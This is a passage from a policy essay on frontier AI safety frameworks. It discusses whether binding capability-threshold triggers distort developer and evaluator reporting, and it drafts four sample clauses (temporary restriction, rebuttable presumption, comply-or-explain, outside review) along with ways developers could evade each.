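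Version 3.0 provides a rough test of whether developers report findings more frankly when the consequences are lighter. If Anthropic crosses its threshold for AI research, it now commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The public version of its August report was still less candid about a possible crossing than the private version Brinsa describes, though Anthropic may have had other reasons for the difference.

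There is no comparable evidence that outside evaluators soften their findings to avoid stopping a release. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions. This is reassuring, but the review was relatively lightweight and no release depended on it. An evaluator who knew that the word "probably" would halt a major product might feel much more pressure to avoid it, or might choose it because they wanted a halt, though both effects are conjecture.

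Binding triggers might make developers test less, but the rarity of human uplift trials isn't good evidence of this, because their expense is enough to explain it. The effect would depend on who has the burden of proof. If only a positive result triggers a response, a developer has an incentive not to test. Under a rule-out standard, a developer that doesn't test has to apply the protections anyway.

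Developers do redefine thresholds, though their motives are harder to establish. Williams and Freund describe a lower threshold in Anthropic's old policy, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and this requirement, and it dropped radiological and nuclear risks without explaining why. Google recalibrated an alert threshold after a model had crossed it, although its framework required only an assessment and a plan in response. Companies therefore move thresholds even when crossing them has few consequences, and binding rules would probably give them more reason to do so.

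### Four partial rules

A developer can bind itself without making every response automatic and permanent. The four sample clauses below do not come from any framework or law. In each, "probably unsafe" means the evaluator thinks the model has more likely than not reached a capability threshold without adequate safeguards.

A temporary response starts at once and lapses unless somebody confirms the finding.

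> When an evaluator finds a model probably unsafe, the developer will restrict its use to safety staff and vetted testers within 24 hours. The restriction ends after 30 days unless a second evaluator confirms the finding.

This limits the harm from a false alarm, but the second evaluator will also make mistakes. With the error rates from the earlier example and a prior of 30%, the first test flags 24 dangerous models and 14 harmless ones out of 100. If the second evaluator has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, the restriction will lapse for about 11 harmless models and 5 dangerous ones. A model whose restriction has lapsed therefore has a 30% chance of being dangerous, the same as before either test. In the cost example, that probability is high enough to justify strong safeguards, so some protection should remain after the restriction ends.

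A developer could evade the clause by delaying the second evaluator's access until day 25, so the clause should count only days on which the evaluator has full access. The developer could also retrain the model slightly and claim that the finding no longer applies, so the restriction would have to cover later versions until somebody had tested them.

A rebuttable presumption instead stays in force until the developer answers it.

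> If the evaluator finds that a model is probably unsafe, the developer will treat the model as having reached the threshold. The developer may rebut this only in writing, by identifying an error in the finding or citing new evidence, and will publish its rebuttal with the evaluator's reply.

Under a rebuttable presumption, the developer has the burden of proof from the start, so it can't avoid acting by delaying. It might still run new tests until one gave a favourable result, or improve its argument without improving its safeguards. Changing the text was a reasonable answer to METR's criticism of the reasoning in the February risk report, but it would be a poor answer to a finding that a model was dangerous. The developer should have to disclose every test it ran after the finding, and the evaluator should state whether the rebuttal changed its estimate. Someone other than the developer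 would also have to decide whether the rebuttal succeeded, because otherwise the presumption would require little more than an explanation.

Under a duty to comply or explain, the developer keeps the final decision but has to defend it publicly.

> Within 14 days of the finding, and before any wider release, the developer will apply the safeguards listed for the threshold or publish its reasons for not doing so, signed by the chief executive.

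The deadline matters because McCandlish's promise to report "in the coming weeks", reproduced by ETV Bharat, committed Anthropic to no particular date. Companies could most easily evade the clause by publishing a vague explanation and calling the details confidential. Williams and Freund also doubt that a report admitting an unacceptable risk while defending a release would alarm people as much as a pause would. If companies explained every time instead of using the safeguards, and nobody objected, the safeguards would become optional. This duty is better suited to weaker findings, or to cases where the listed safeguards clearly don't fit the danger.

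The last clause gives the decision to an outside body.

> The developer will not release a model found probably unsafe, or use it to train other models, until the review body judges its safeguards adequate. The body will decide within 21 days of receiving the evidence it requests.

In Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?*, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested a version of this in 2023 that would write a pause into the contract between a developer and an outside auditor. Developers that used the same auditor would all face the same kind of rule, so they would gain less by carrying on while one company stopped. Schuett thought that a direct agreement between developers to pause would probably violate antitrust law, but that a version based on audits might be less problematic. He considered the lack of reliable evaluations the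 main obstacle.

Having an outside body decide is the best protection against commercial pressure, and Collman and colleagues want auditors and regulators to have the power to halt dangerous research. But today's evaluators have no such power, and a developer could evade a contract granting it by choosing a lenient auditor or ending the agreement. Sending evidence late would not help the developer, because the 21 days begin only when the outside body has the evidence it requested. The developer could still use the model internally for work other than training, so a finding about loss of control would need a wider restriction.

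A developer could combine these clauses. The temporary restriction would begin automatically because it costs relatively little, and the developer would use the 30 days to prepare a rebuttal. The outside body would decide whether to halt for months only if the evaluator still disagreed. A halt that long is the most expensive step, so it would not be automatic or left to the company that would bear the cost.

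None of the clauses would have applied to METR's finding that a crossing was "plausible", because they all require "probably". An evaluator who wanted to avoid a confrontation could choose the weaker word. Requiring a probability range with every finding would make this harder, and a lower trigger for the temporary restriction, such as 20%, would apply to more doubtful cases.

A developer could also delete the clause, which California's law allows if the developer publishes the change and its reasons. A law or contract could prevent changes from applying to models that evaluators have already tested. If the same protection appears only in a voluntary policy, the developer can delete that protection too.
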